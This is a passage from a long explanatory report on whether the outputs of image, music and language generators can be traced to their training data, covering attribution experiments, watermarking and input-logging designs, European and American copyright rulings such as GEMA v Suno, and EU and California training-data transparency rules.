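James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the paper gives reason to think attribution will fail for "interesting models". The experiments are still far from such models, since a generator trained on a billion images uses about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. Dai and Gifford extended their power law to 100 million images in their 2024 study and predicted a radius too small to notice.

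Nothing in the results suggests that the trend reverses, but commercial training sets differ from experimental ones in more than size. The researchers mostly enlarged their sets by adding more of the same thing, such as more faces to a collection of faces. A company that scrapes the web also adds new subjects, many of them rare. It may have a billion pictures and still only 40 of a particular beetle, or 40 by a particular illustrator. If the redundancy conjecture is right, single works could still matter in these cases.

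Commercial generators also differ in architecture, since they don't normally have separate components trained on different parts of the data. In most of the ensembles, only about half of the components were trained on a given picture, and averaging could weaken one component's memory of it before it affects the output. Single models might therefore depend more on individual pictures than ensembles do.

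The ensemble may also exaggerate how fast the radius falls as the training set grows. When the training set is small, components trained on different images make quite different predictions, so switching off half of them changes the picture regardless of which unit they were trained on. With more data, the components' predictions converge, much as those of Kadkhodaie's two models did, and this source of change disappears, which would explain part of the fall. The small radii at the largest sizes remain good evidence, because they include both this source of change and the effect of removing the unit.

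The retrained models don't have this problem, but they cover only small pictures of digits and clothing, and the digit models were trained on at most 1,024 images. Dai and Gifford (2024) compared the most similar images with the most influential ones. The two lists overlapped in 272 cases for the ensemble, close to the 283 for retraining, but that test was also very small.

Memorised works are a clear exception. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that models trained on about a billion images can produce near-copies, at a rate of roughly one in a million. An average over 100 pictures would almost certainly miss these. Dai and Gifford propose that a developer could calculate each output's radius and generate again until it was low enough. They argue that such outputs might defeat the claim that the developer had access to a work, which must be shown in copyright cases. A company would need to build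 its generator as an ensemble to calculate the radius without heavy computation.

### Prompts that name an artist

Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that an AI-generated image might still resemble a Picasso even if all of Picasso's work were removed from the training data. Dai and Gifford didn't test anything like this. Their prompted ensembles generated celebrity faces, and none of their experiments prompted for an artist by name. Such a prompt may make the output depend on a much smaller part of the training data, the pictures whose captions contain the name.

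Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate an artist by name. For 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, they searched the training captions for each name and discarded pictures that didn't match the style, using an encoder. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and measured their similarity to the training pictures with CSD. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and looked for where similarity first jumped.

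| Model | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 pictures | 198 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 pictures | 241 pictures |

An art expert who rated pictures for 20 of the styles agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. The older models' training data had 2.3 billion pictures, so 198 pictures is about one in 12 million. If these thresholds are right, removing all 300 pictures by a modern artist would stop the model from imitating the artist by name, however large the rest of the training set, but removing only one of them would make almost no difference.

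However, Verma and colleagues compared different artists within one model rather than retraining any models. They assumed that an artist with 50 pictures shows what would happen to a more famous artist whose pictures were cut to 50. But famous artists may also have more imitators, and the separately trained text encoder may know their names better. The researchers suspect that a change of text encoder explains the higher thresholds in version 2.1. It is also difficult to count an artist's pictures. A model seemed to imitate Gustav Adolf Mossa after only 19 pictures, but another 15,850 were captioned just "Mossa".

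The thresholds apply to ordinary training, in which an artist's pictures are scattered among billions of others. A model can learn a style from far fewer pictures if they come at the end of training. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out as much art as they could. They also replaced CLIP with a text encoder trained without images. They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 of that artist's paintings.

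After filtering, about 0.7% of the photographs the researchers inspected still contained some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings in a sample of 10,000, but the whole set could still contain up to about 2,700.

Even so, the generator imitated the artists well. Its pictures had an average CSD score of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, and people judged its style closer to the artist's 76.2% of the time. Having seen more art did help Stable Diffusion when it used a method that copies style from a reference picture. People then preferred the generator's pictures only 31.5% of the time.

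This experiment suggests that a generator doesn't need most artists' work and that a large training set doesn't always dilute the influence of a small source. Almost all of the model's training images were photographs, but it learned each artist's style from a few paintings used at the end of training. Removing all of an artist's paintings would leave no add-on and no reason to expect that style, but the experiment didn't test whether any single painting could be left out.

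They did run an embedding search for the sources of some outputs, using a method from Wang, Efros and colleagues. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five matches were all paintings from the add-on's training set. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs, even though the add-on had learned those styles from the artists' paintings.

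## Can a system be built to record its sources?

Influence estimates are uncertain because they reconstruct a model's sources after the fact. For music, the law firm Venable (2026) argues for recording source information as early as possible instead of reconstructing it after a release. Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensembles, for example, are designed in advance for attribution and make exact removal possible. Other developers log the works a user supplies, hide marks in training pictures, or build language models around concepts that people can inspect.

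### Logging what the user supplies

*Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the music a model is trained on from the "inference set", the music available to users when they generate something. In this design from Sony AI, the user picks one or more reference songs from a catalogue, and the system checks that the rights holders allow the intended use. The model then generates new music from an encoding of those songs, and the system pays the songs' owners according to its log.

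Rights holders can set detailed conditions, such as allowing a song as a general reference but not the use of its guitar sound alone, or allowing private use but not commercial release. The default is no use, and they can withdraw permission later. Users who don't have a song in mind can type a description, and an embedding search suggests candidates. The system uses similarity only for this search, because the log lists the songs users actually pick.

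Morreale and colleagues call the link between an output and its reference songs certain, but only the songs' use as inputs is certain. The model might have produced much the same music with any other songs. The log may also be incomplete. If a user picks a song for its guitar sound and specifies nothing else, the melody and rhythm come from what the model learned in training, unless the system chooses more reference songs itself. The paper describes a design and doesn't test a working system.

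Chatbots that look up documents before answering already work in a similar way. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a design that takes account of attribution, because the system can list the documents it retrieved. It reports that creators still object, since a reader who is satisfied with the answer may never follow the link.

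### Testing whether the logged music matters

MixAudio, the generator that Kim and colleagues presented in October 2026, records its inputs. *From Generation to Attribution*, an earlier paper by several of the same people, proposed storing music in small blocks and logging every use. It did not establish whether the logged music would shape the result, which the newer study tests.

MixAudio generates stems, the separate instrument parts of a track. It accepts only registered audio as input and takes no text prompts. For each stem, the user supplies a prompt recording meant to set the timbre and playing style. The user can also supply a context, a mix of existing stems that the new part should fit. The system logs which prompt it used for each stem and which context it used for each section of the track.

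To test whether these inputs matter, Kim and colleagues replaced one, kept the other and regenerated the stem. This leave-one-out test on the inputs takes one more generation instead of a new training run. The table gives the average similarity between the generated stem and the recording named in each row.

| Input replaced | Similarity measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre, to the new prompt | 0.63 | 0.89 |
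| Prompt | Timbre, to the old prompt | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Prompt | Harmony, to the unchanged context | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Context | Harmony, to the new context | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Context | Harmony, to the old context | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Context | Timbre, to the unchanged prompt | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Even real stems score only 0.20 for harmony with the music they were recorded for, and unrelated music scores 0.02, so the system's harmony scores are not as low as they look. Timbre therefore follows the prompt, and harmony follows the context. ACE-Step 1.5, the only comparable system the researchers found, also took its timbre from the prompt, but its harmony never scored above 0.10 with any context. A log of ACE-Step's inputs would include a context that had hardly affected the harmony.

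When the researchers swapped the context, they also changed the beat positions and, where available, the musical key, which MixAudio receives as separate inputs. Some of the change in harmony may come from the key rather than the context recording. The figures are also averages over thousands of stems, so they don't prove that a particular prompt shaped a particular output. Someone with access to the system could test that by repeating the swap for that output.

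Seventeen music students, who didn't know which stems were real, rated 48 cases from 1 to 5. MixAudio's stems scored 3.29 for matching the prompt, compared with 2.54 for ACE-Step's and 3.99 for the real stems. They scored 3.36 for fitting the context, compared with 2.39 for ACE-Step's and 3.76 for the real stems. So the students heard the influence too, though they gave MixAudio only 2.80 for sound quality.

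### Looking for copies that the log misses

Kim and colleagues built the musicDNA model to recognise different versions of the same piece, and used it to find copies of training recordings that nobody had supplied. It compares compositions, whereas general-purpose embeddings such as CLAP mostly reflect timbre.

They checked 994 generated stems. For half of these, they gave MixAudio exactly the inputs it had received in training, the situation most likely to bring out memorised music. Four search tools, including musicDNA, flagged 171 stems as unusually close to a training stem. Three listeners then compared each flagged stem with its match.

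The listeners found 32 reproductions. In 31 of them, the matching training stem was a second copy of the recording that the prompt came from, which someone had registered twice, so the log already named the right owner. The remaining output reproduced a recording whose owner was missing from the log. Given the same inputs, the model reproduced that recording with all eight random seeds the researchers tried, but it never did so without the context. A memorised recording may therefore appear only with one particular input, and an audit that uses other inputs would miss it.

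musicDNA flagged 59 stems, including 29 of the 32 reproductions, while CLAP found only one. Two of the six earlier audits of music generators that Kim and colleagues reviewed had searched with CLAP, so they could have missed most copies of this kind.

The true number of copies may also be higher in MixAudio, since the listeners heard only flagged stems. The audit left out bass and drums, and the system doesn't generate vocals. Twelve of the paper's 13 authors work for Neutune, the company that makes MixAudio, and all three listeners are authors. The listeners didn't know which tool had flagged a stem, and all three chose the same category for 84% of the matches. An audit by outsiders would still be more convincing, but they would need access to the company's catalogue.

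### Hiding marks in the training pictures

Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024), in *ProMark*, mark the training data instead of logging inputs. They divide the training pictures into groups, such as one per artist, and give each group a code of 160 bits. A watermarking program turns the code into a faint pattern W, which they add to every picture in the group:

marked picture = picture + m × W

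where m is the strength of the mark. They then train a diffusion model on the marked pictures. Besides the usual error, the training penalises the model when a decoder can't read the right code in its output. To attribute a new picture, the decoder reads its code and picks the group whose code agrees on the most bits.

Without the extra penalty, accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. An artist who watermarks pictures before posting them therefore can't expect the mark to reappear in a company's outputs unless the developer trains the model to reproduce it.

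At full strength, the marks cause visible bubble-like flaws, so the researchers mostly used them at 30% strength. This table compares ProMark at that strength with the best of five embedding searches.

| Training pictures | Groups | ProMark | Best embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock, by template | 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
| WikiArt, by artist | 23 | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| WikiArt, by style | 28 | 98.1% | 60.8% |
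| ImageNet, by object | 1,000 | 83.1% | 62.8% |

These results make the method look better than it is, because the model didn't have to create pictures from scratch. The researchers took real pictures kept out of training, marked them, added noise and had the model remove it. They also tested the method on entirely new pictures from an ImageNet model that generates a requested kind of object. ProMark identified 87.3% of these correctly, compared with 50.2% for the best embedding search.

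Accuracy fell from 100% with 10 groups to 82% with 65,536, as the decoder began to confuse the codes. The larger test doesn't show how well ProMark would separate 65,536 artists, many with similar styles, because it had only 24 pictures per group and each group was a set of near-identical stock images. Editing also weakens the marks, lowering accuracy on generated pictures from 95.1% to an average of 89.5% across 14 kinds of damage, including blur and noise. When each picture carried one mark for its medium and another for its subject, ProMark identified both correctly 84.7% of the time.

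A mark in an output is good evidence that the model trained on marked pictures from that group, because two unrelated 160-bit codes agree on only about 80 bits by chance. Asnani and colleagues say that the mark demonstrates causation, but one of their own tests shows that it doesn't establish that those pictures influenced the output. When they gave the model a picture of one kind of object with the mark of another, the model replaced the mark with the one for the object in the picture 94% of the time. The model has learned to add a group's mark whenever it produces something it associates with that group.

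Suppose a model trained on marked paintings by Monet and Sisley produces a river scene that draws on both. If it adds only Monet's mark, Sisley gets no credit. The mark also doesn't show that the model would have produced a different picture without Monet's paintings. For the test on new pictures, the researchers fine-tuned a model already trained on ImageNet to add the marks, so it could draw those objects before it learned any of the marks.

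Marks may not transfer well to music. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising*, Sony AI researchers found that current audio watermarks don't survive AI-powered compression. Many music generators, including MixAudio, compress recordings this way before the model receives them.

### Language models built to be inspected

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token it generates to its prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. The evidence that it can trace tokens to concepts is very different from the evidence that it can trace them to training data.

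For concepts, the tracing is part of the model's calculation. Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, it rewrites its activations as a sum:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a direction for one of more than 33,000 named concepts, each Uⱼ is a direction for an unnamed concept, kᵢ and uⱼ are their strengths, and ε is the remainder. The last step of the model is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these terms. This attribution is more reliable than one based on features found afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, because the model itself uses these directions. But it doesn't show which texts the model learned a concept from.

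To find related training data, the system runs a similarity search, which converts the model's activations for a passage into an embedding and returns the closest of about 11 billion pieces of training text. In the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". When they searched with pieces of the training text itself, the right piece was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't test whether the results influenced an output.

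Guide Labs goes further in its publicity. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), it promises that when a model closely reproduces something, tracing reveals which documents the model drew from and makes copyright exposure auditable. One example is a generated story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville. The search returned a passage about visiting an old farmer with ducks and a horse, which Guide Labs offers as evidence that creative style has traceable origins. Both texts read like children's stories, but nothing else connects them. The company has since built Steerling-8B into Clarity, an invitation-only product. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) repeat the claim that it can trace outputs to training data.

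Outside researchers have tested the concepts but not the tracing of training data. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and tried to correct its mistakes by changing the concepts most associated with medical danger. Switching these concepts off corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but also spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, which wasn't significantly different. Setting the danger concepts to high values taken from emergencies the model had recognised did little better, correcting 19 and spoiling 24. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the exact sum which concepts to change, although a better way of choosing them might have worked.

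*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, a system that connects predictions more directly to training data by passing them through a small number of learned prototypes, each tied to a neighbourhood of similar training examples. Its developers say this makes attribution take much less computation. If it works as they describe, an inspector could see which neighbourhoods a prediction relied on, though each is a group of examples rather than a single work.

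### The music behind the base model

An input log covers only the works supplied for one output. MixAudio can build a part from a prompt of one or two seconds because it has already learned from many other recordings, but the log doesn't credit their owners for that general skill. The swap tests can't measure what those recordings contributed either, because the model's parameters stay the same throughout.

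Morreale and colleagues accept this limit and propose that developers pay separately for training. A developer could pay a flat rate to every artist in the training set or divide royalties by influence estimates, which they think might be fairer even though the estimates are uncertain. They also propose payment for the data used to train supporting parts such as codecs and text encoders. This matters in cases like Rutkowski's, where the text encoder may have supplied part of the style.

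This is a good answer for a flat payment, because the developer needs to know only which works were in the training set, and it can log those exactly. Neutune's catalogue, for example, is licensed for both training and use in the service. But *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) points out that deals between companies don't by themselves establish where all the training data came from, or show that musicians consented or were paid fairly.

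Neither record shows how to divide the money between the people whose music trained the model and the people whose recordings a user supplied. The division is easiest to defend when the base model has learned little of what the supplied works contribute. Ren and colleagues came close to this with a generator that was trained on photographs and then learned each artist's style from a few known paintings. The division is harder to defend for a model trained on thousands of guitar recordings. If a user wants a famous guitarist's tone and chooses a cheap soundalike as the prompt, the log will correctly list the soundalike, and the guitarist will receive only what the training licence pays.

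## What must be proved in a copyright case, and can attribution prove it?

The guitarist whose tone reaches a generated song through a soundalike would probably get no help from copyright law either, because it doesn't cover a tone or a way of playing. A claimant has to show that someone copied a particular work and that the copied material was protected expression. Influence scores estimate how much a work affected a model or an output, which is related to copying but doesn't show whether the copied material was protected.

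### The elements of infringement

In the United States, a claimant must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work, as the Supreme Court explained in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Courts usually divide the copying requirement in two. The claimant must first show copying in fact, meaning that the defendant took material from the work rather than creating it independently. Few claimants can prove this directly, so most show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features better explained by copying than by coincidence. The claimant must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe.

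EU law gives authors control over reproduction of a work in whole or in part, and a part is protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. German courts ask whether the later work keeps a sufficient distance from the earlier one, meaning that the earlier work's creative elements are no longer recognisable in it. In the UK, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 restricts copying the whole or a substantial part of a work, directly or indirectly, and judges give more weight to the quality of what the defendant took than to the quantity. In all these systems, someone who independently creates a similar work doesn't infringe.

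None of these tests protects a style by itself, though a shared style can count as part of a broader similarity. In 1987, a federal court in New York compared Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan with the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson*. The court treated style as one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also copied details of the buildings and the layout.

The 11,000 images in Kelly McKernan's style therefore don't infringe merely because they look like McKernan's work. If a concept-level method could trace that style perfectly to McKernan's paintings, it would prove an influence that copyright law allows. Tracing a character such as Pikachu could be more useful to a claimant, since copyright can protect a distinctive character.

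In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) raises the same problem for songs. A track could score 4% Billy Joel, or much more, without infringing copyright if the shared material is common to thousands of songs. A low score doesn't clear a track either, because the track might still contain one distinctive phrase from another song's chorus.

*GEMA v Suno* is the most detailed judgment on a music generator so far. The German collecting society GEMA sued the American company Suno over six songs, including Boney M.'s "Rasputin". Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the second part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim". The composers had combined that part with new material, including a refrain with no counterpart in the folk song, and the court based the song's protection on that combination. An influence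 function could give "Rasputin" a high score for an output that shared only the folk melody.

The court also had to decide who owned the rights, including whether a composer's power of attorney still applied after his death. Examining a model could not have settled these questions.

### Did the developer copy the work for training?

A claimant can object to the copies a developer makes for training, to the trained model itself as a copy, or to an output. The table gives the results of six cases. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* and PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, both from August 2026, report most of the European results.

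| Case | What the court decided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | The model contained song lyrics, and its outputs infringed | Under appeal in August 2026 |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | The training copies, the model and the outputs all infringed | Not final in October 2026 |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Stable Diffusion's parameters don't store copies of training images | No appeal ruling by August 2026 |
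| *Bartz v Anthropic*, California, 2025 | Training on purchased books was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Settlement approved on July 20, 2026 |
| *Kadrey v Meta*, California, 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | Ruling for Meta on fair use in June 2025 |
| *Andersen v Stability AI*, California | No decision yet on whether anyone infringed | Summary judgment hearing due in September 2027 |

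Training starts with copying files, so the question of fact is usually simple. Suno accepted that its training data included the six songs, which it had taken from YouTube by getting around a barrier to downloading. It then converted and backed up the files. Andersen relied on a name search, which was enough for her claim to proceed. Neither claimant had to show that the works affected an output.

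*Bartz* goes further, because a copy can infringe even if it never influenced a model. In Munich Regional Court I's summary of the case, the pirated books at issue had not yet been used for training, so an influence function would have given them a score of zero. Anthropic had downloaded them for a central library, and the California judge considered that infringement in itself. According to PPC Land, Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle.

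Attribution could matter when a developer keeps its training data secret. A membership test, or a high influence score that an independent laboratory could reproduce, might help show that a work was in the training data. But calculating influence normally requires that data, and anyone who has it can search it for the work. *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (Brando, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, describes influence functions and membership inference as proofs of concept that aren't ready for large models.

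Once a US claimant has proved copying, the developer can argue fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The American decisions depended partly on what the models produced. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't allege that any output reproduced their books, and the judge said they would have a different case if outputs infringed. In *Kadrey*, prompts designed to extract training text recovered at most 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The *Kadrey* judge thought generators might flood the market for human work, but the plaintiffs had presented no evidence that this had happened to them.

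That kind of harm doesn't depend on influence. A generated romance novel can take sales from a novelist whose books contributed nothing to it, so even a perfect attribution method would miss much of the harm that the *Kadrey* judge had in mind.

The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use because the outputs recognisably reproduced the songs. It also reasoned that, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a substantially similar song. If each visitor entered one such prompt, the result would be about 12,600 similar songs a month. This estimate is weak because it assumes that people commonly type in the lyrics of existing songs, which GEMA asserted and Suno denied.

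### Does the model contain the work?

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the same Munich court considered nine German song lyrics. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court held that simple prompts didn't make users responsible for what ChatGPT produced. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges assessed memorisation by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the outputs, and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the tokens in memorised lyrics were often close to 100%. Those probabilities come from inside the model, but they aren't influence scores, because they don't show how the model would have behaved without the lyrics.

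For *GEMA v Suno*, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" into Suno. They gave no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other songs. Suno returns two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had about 350 versions of "Atemlos" and submitted the one that showed the copying most clearly.

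Suno argued that the lyrics had steered the model, since the number of syllables and the pattern of stresses limit the possible rhythms and melodies. The court disagreed because the same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track, and they don't determine the key, the chords or the intervals of the tune. The court also cited research in which nonsense words that sounded like a song's lyrics led Suno's model to produce music close to the original.

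Selecting from so many attempts is not a serious flaw, because even in a few hundred settings of the "Big in Japan" lyrics, a whole song is very unlikely to match the original's melody, harmony and arrangement by luck. The case is weaker for short or formulaic passages. A control would have helped, such as giving Suno the lyrics of songs it had never been trained on and counting how often the results resembled the original music.

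Suno also argued that its parameters didn't have enough space to store even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA needed to prove only that six songs were in the model. It also refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on whether the songs were stored, partly because, in its view, whether storage in parameters counts as reproduction is a legal question. It compared the parameters to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail and keeps the work in a form that people can't perceive without a machine.

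German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find patterns and other information. The court held that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes to prepare training data, but not works that remain in the model. If the ruling is upheld on appeal, proof of memorisation could make a developer lose a German case it would otherwise win.

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. After hearing expert evidence on how such models work, it found that the parameters don't store copies of the training images. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Munich ruling directly contradicts this one, and that part of Getty's case failed because the training took place outside the UK.

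The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. Carlini and colleagues could extract only a tiny fraction of Stable Diffusion's training images. A court can therefore be right that a model doesn't store its training set, even though a model tested on six famous songs may reproduce all six recognisably. The rulings do disagree on the law, because the Munich judges treated parameters that can reproduce a work as a copy of it. The EU's Court of Justice is due to consider memorisation in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Gemini.

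Influence scores might have misled the court in Munich. Suno said that training data can contain several versions of a work, and that this strengthens the links a model learns between the lyrics or title and the music. The leave-one-out score for one recording of "Daddy Cool" could be close to zero even though the model reproduced the song, because the other versions would still be in the training data. GEMA claimed rights in the compositions, so the test would have had to leave out every recording of the song, including covers.

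### Does the output infringe?

The Munich judges compared the music in the outputs with the originals themselves. The test was whether creative elements were recognisable, and they needed no information from the model to apply it. They considered themselves reasonably familiar with music and also able to judge as average listeners. PPC Land reports that they examined details such as alternating bass figures and the replacement of one kind of sixth with another, and concluded that a listener could still recognise the originals despite the changes.

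Attribution might help more with copying in fact. The Munich court inferred copying partly because Suno offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. If Suno had trained a second model without any version of "Forever Young", given it the same prompt, and got the same tune, that would have been strong evidence that the lyrics and genre lead to the melody, as Suno claimed. If the second model had not produced the tune, GEMA's case would have been even stronger. Either side could use the result, but only Suno had the data and the model needed to run the test.

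No court in these six cases is known to have relied on an influence score. The Munich judgment in *GEMA v Suno* mentions two ways to demonstrate memorisation: comparing outputs with known training data or, when the data is unknown, measuring the model's certainty in its output. McBrearty sees no obvious rule against admitting an attribution score as evidence, but expects an opposing expert to rebut it easily because it doesn't separate protected expression from common material. The scores also predicted the behaviour of small retrained models only loosely, so they would be hard to defend under cross-examination as evidence about one song in a commercial generator.

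Scores could still be useful before trial. A claimant who gained access to a developer's systems could use the scores to pick out a few hundred candidates from millions of training works, then compare those with the output by eye or ear. An error in the scores would waste some time but wouldn't decide the case.

### Could attribution affect damages?

In the United States, a claimant can recover her losses and the profits attributable to the infringement. She has to prove the infringer's revenue, and the infringer then has to show which part of the profit came from other sources. A developer might use influence scores to argue that her works contributed almost nothing, while she might use the same scores to claim a share of the profit.

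Neither could rely on the numbers. Good methods rank works usefully, but the retraining tests don't show that they measure how much each work contributed. The share also depends on whether influence is counted by work or by artist. A large influence may have come entirely from an artist's style, for which copyright law awards nothing.

Courts have ways to avoid the calculation. An American owner whose work was registered in time can choose statutory damages, which fall within a fixed range for each work infringed. German law allows damages based on the licence fee the parties would reasonably have agreed. The Munich court hasn't set a sum for Suno to pay. It ordered the company to disclose its revenue since July 2023 from infringing three of the songs and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", the only ones for which GEMA had asked for damages. Working out how much of a general music generator's subscription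 revenue comes from four songs will be difficult, even with influence scores.

### Do unattributable outputs refute access?

Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access" when a developer trains on enough data. Access matters in copyright law because nobody can copy a work without encountering it in some form. A composer who has never heard a song hasn't copied it, however similar their own song is. With a diffusion ensemble, a developer can remove a work completely and generate the picture again. If the same picture appears, it came from a system that never processed the work. Software companies have long used a similar defence, in which programmers who have never seen a rival's code write a compatible program.

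That is evidence about copying, but access is a separate element. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), a federal appeals court described access as an opportunity to view or copy the work. The Isley Brothers had recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in the 1960s, and the singer Michael Bolton released a song with the same title in 1991. The court upheld a verdict against Bolton on the theory that he had heard the earlier song as a teenager and copied it subconsciously. The Isleys' side didn't have to prove that he would have written a different song if he had never heard theirs.

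A work's presence in the training set is good evidence of access, even if retraining the model without the work would change the picture little or not at all. The developer had more than an opportunity to view or copy the work, because its program opened the file and adjusted the model's parameters in response.

The experiment could still rebut the inference of copying, but it would have to remove more than the original work. Suppose a photograph appears in the training data 30 times, once on the photographer's website and 29 times as a repost. If the model still produced the picture after the original was removed, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model learned it from reposts, since copying a repost is still copying the photograph. The test would have to remove all 30, along with crops and close imitations, because a model may not need an exact copy to reproduce a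 work, as Liu and colleagues found with text.

If the model still produced the picture after such a thorough removal, the photographer's claim against that output would be much weaker. The likeness would probably come from features that many photographs share, such as a common pose or a sunset over water, which copyright may not protect. Her claim over the copies made for training would be unaffected.

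The evidence would also have to concern the output in dispute, not the model's average output. Gifford told MIT that companies need to revise their models so they can show that their outputs don't derive from individual people or works. He sees this as an obligation, not a loophole. No developer in the six cases is known to have offered such proof.

James Grimmelmann told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would reliably distinguish copying from coincidence. He expects it to fail for the models that matter, so he thinks courts and technologists will need other methods for assessing copying. The Munich court had used one less than three weeks earlier, when it compared outputs with songs that Suno admitted using and cited, among other research, a paper on memorisation that Grimmelmann co-wrote. That method works when a model reproduces a famous song almost whole and the developer admits having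 trained on it. It helps an illustrator much less when a generated picture loosely echoes one of her compositions and she can't find out whether the company ever had her work.

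## What do transparency and provenance rules ask for?

Transparency laws may offer some help to an illustrator who can't find out whether a company had her work. The EU and California now make developers describe their training data and mark the files their systems generate. From these descriptions and marks, people can learn what went into a dataset or where a file came from, but not whose work shaped an output.

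### Describing the training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their models' training content. The duty began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2, 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

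The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for developers to fill in. According to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a summary should describe the public and private datasets, name the large public ones, and give the names of the developer's web crawlers and their collection period. It should also list the top 10% of the internet domains the crawlers scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

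If a developer scraped a million domains, its list would have 100,000 entries, and an illustrator's small portfolio site would probably not be among them. She might find Pinterest, but she wouldn't know whether the crawler took any of her pictures from it. If the summary names a public collection such as LAION, she can search it herself, as Sarah Andersen did. If the collection is private, she can only ask the developer. The European Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' questions about particular domains, but doesn't require it.

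The law's recitals, reprinted by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX (2024), deliberately ask for a summary of the training data that is "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. According to *Recital 108* (DATUREX, 2024), the AI Office checks that a summary exists and a copyright policy is in place, but doesn't assess the training data work by work. The Office could therefore accept a summary without finding out whether a particular drawing was in the data.

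Some generators may also fall outside Article 53. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used enough computing power and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video, so a model that produces only instrumental music may not qualify.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any kind of generative system released or substantially changed since 2022 and offered to Californians. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary must include their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and the dates of collection. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The Act doesn't require a list of domains or works. A company could say only that it had collected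 billions of pictures from the public web, some of them in copyright, and the illustrator would learn almost nothing.

The UK has no equivalent duty. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on how developers use copyright works, including whether they should disclose this use, but didn't require developers to disclose anything.

### Marking generated files

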